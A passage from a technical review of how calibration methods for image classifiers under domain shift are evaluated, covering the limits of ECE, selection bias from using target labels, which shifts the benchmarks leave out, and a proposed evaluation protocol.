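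ECE also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so a network that is 8 points overconfident on one domain and 8 points underconfident on another has the same ECE on both. The two errors have different consequences for a hospital that uses confidence to decide which scans a doctor should review. Pooling images from both domains before computing ECE is worse because the errors can cancel, as Yu and colleagues found with a single temperature for many corruptions.

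### Choosing settings with target labels

Benchmarks include target labels for scoring, and researchers can easily use those labels to choose a training length, a loss weight or a calibrator's settings. Even a modest search can produce a large false improvement. If ten settings are equally good and their measured ECEs vary only by chance, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, the lowest measurement will be about 7 points below the true ECE they share. This false improvement is nearly twice the gap between TransCal and the source temperature in the nine-task results of Wang and colleagues.

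Hu and colleagues chose PseudoCal's blending proportion after tests on DomainNet and Office-Home, which may have inflated its lead on those two datasets. It beat the next-best calibrator by 6.0 points on DomainNet and 4.3 on Office-Home, but by 1.9 on Office-31 and 2.8 on VisDA-2017, where the researchers had not compared proportions. The smaller leads may be fairer estimates of what the method gains on a new dataset. But the datasets also differ in size and difficulty, so the choice of proportion may explain only part of the difference.

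The choice of checkpoint matters as much as the calibrator's settings. Hu and colleagues saw target NLL overfit during adaptation, so a researcher who stopped training at the lowest target NLL would report a better calibrated network than a developer without target labels could obtain. Roschewitz and colleagues avoided this by keeping the checkpoint with the best balanced accuracy (the mean of the per-class accuracies) on validation data. They also set the strength of label smoothing and entropy regularisation using source calibration alone, reasoning that a developer would not have the shifted test set in advance.

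### Shifts the benchmarks leave out or mix together

ImageNet-C's 75 corrupted sets all contain the same photographs, and its 15 corruptions belong to four families: noise, blur, weather and digital effects. A method that copes well with blur therefore gets credit for it several times. Success on corrupted photographs may also not carry over to natural shifts, where density-aware calibration had mixed results. Corruption tests can show how confidence responds as images get steadily worse, but a ranking of methods on them needs confirmation on natural shifts.

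Roschewitz and colleagues list DomainNet as a shift in both image type and class frequencies. TransCal and the expectation consistency loss assume covariate shift, an assumption that a change in class frequencies can violate. If such a method fails on DomainNet, the cause may be the change in image type, the change in class frequencies, or both.

Researchers could separate these causes by measuring ECE twice, once on all target images and once on a sample that matches the source's class frequencies. Suppose ECE is 15% on all the sketches and 9% on the matched sample. That 9% cannot come from the difference in class frequencies, so correcting for frequencies alone would not be enough. This check needs target labels, but only for evaluation.

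Pretraining makes it harder to say what counts as a new domain. The 50-layer networks that Wang and colleagues adapted on Office-Home started from ImageNet weights, so a network with clipart as its source had already learnt from photographs. The problem is greater for foundation models such as CLIP, whose training images come from the web, where sketches, clipart and paintings are common. Roschewitz and colleagues attribute the better calibration of fine-tuned foundation models to pretraining rather than size. But pretraining could help because it produces features that work on unfamiliar images, or because it includes images like those in the test. Varying model size cannot separate these explanations. Scans from a hospital that has never released its data would be a better test.

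Most of these experiments also assume that every target image belongs to one of the source classes. Suppose a tenth of the images at a new camera site show species absent from the classifier's training data. The classifier is 70% accurate and perfectly calibrated on the other images. On the new species, its average confidence is 50%, but all of its predictions are wrong. Overall accuracy is then 63%, mean confidence is 68%, and ECE is at least 5%. A higher temperature could bring mean confidence down to 63%, but it would make the classifier underconfident on the species it was trained on. Hu and colleagues accept that PseudoCal may not suit this setting because it relies on temperature scaling.

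### Findings that agree across groups

Wang and colleagues and Hu and colleagues disagree about TransCal but agree on much else. In both papers, the CDAN networks were overconfident on average, and a source-fitted temperature reduced ECE but left it about 2.6 times as high as the oracle temperature did. CPCS and vector scaling, which fits a separate factor for each class, did worse than the source temperature in both papers. Matrix scaling, which fits a full matrix of factors, raised average ECE from an uncorrected 14.6% to 24.3% in the experiments of Hu and colleagues, and from 26.8% to about 29% in those of Wang and colleagues. These agreements are more convincing than either paper's ranking of its own method, because they held even though uncorrected ECE was almost twice as high in one paper as in the other.

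The oracle results also show that a single well-chosen temperature can remove most of the top-label calibration error on these datasets. The main obstacle is choosing that temperature without target labels.

### A sound protocol

A comparison that avoided most of these problems would follow these steps:

1. **Fix the networks.** Train them once, apply every calibrator to the same networks, and publish their logits. Other groups could then recompute any score and find out whether a disagreement comes from the networks or the calibrators.
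2. **Select on source data.** Choose checkpoints and settings with source images, or with a separate target domain that plays no part in the final test.
3. **Repeat the training.** Use at least five random seeds, and preferably ten, and report the spread as well as the average.
4. **Give ECE with an interval.** State the number and type of bins, and resample both images and training runs to obtain the interval. Tasks that share a target should count as one group.
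5. **Split the Brier score.** Report its calibration term separately, so that readers can tell better calibration from better predictions.
6. **Put accuracy and mean confidence alongside.** Together they show whether a network is overconfident or underconfident, and whether a change in ECE came from its predictions or its confidence.
7. **Show every domain.** Include the source domain, where a correction for shift may do harm.
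8. **Include an oracle temperature and a crude baseline.** The oracle shows how much a single temperature could achieve. Multiplying the source temperature by a fixed number, chosen in advance, would show whether a complicated method does more than lower confidence everywhere.

The oracle needs a precise definition because papers construct it differently. Wang and colleagues and Hu and colleagues fit a single temperature using target labels, while Dong and colleagues use target labels with a differentiable version of ECE as the training loss. The oracle of Dong and colleagues has an ECE of about 1% or less on house numbers, but even the best single temperature may not reach that.

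A hospital that installs a classifier can also measure calibration on its own scans. If the classifier is about 70% accurate, the hospital could use 200 randomly chosen, labelled scans to estimate the gap between mean confidence and accuracy to within about 6 points, or 1,000 scans to estimate it to within about 3. Two hundred scans are enough to detect overconfidence of 20 points, but not to distinguish a gap of 3 points from none.
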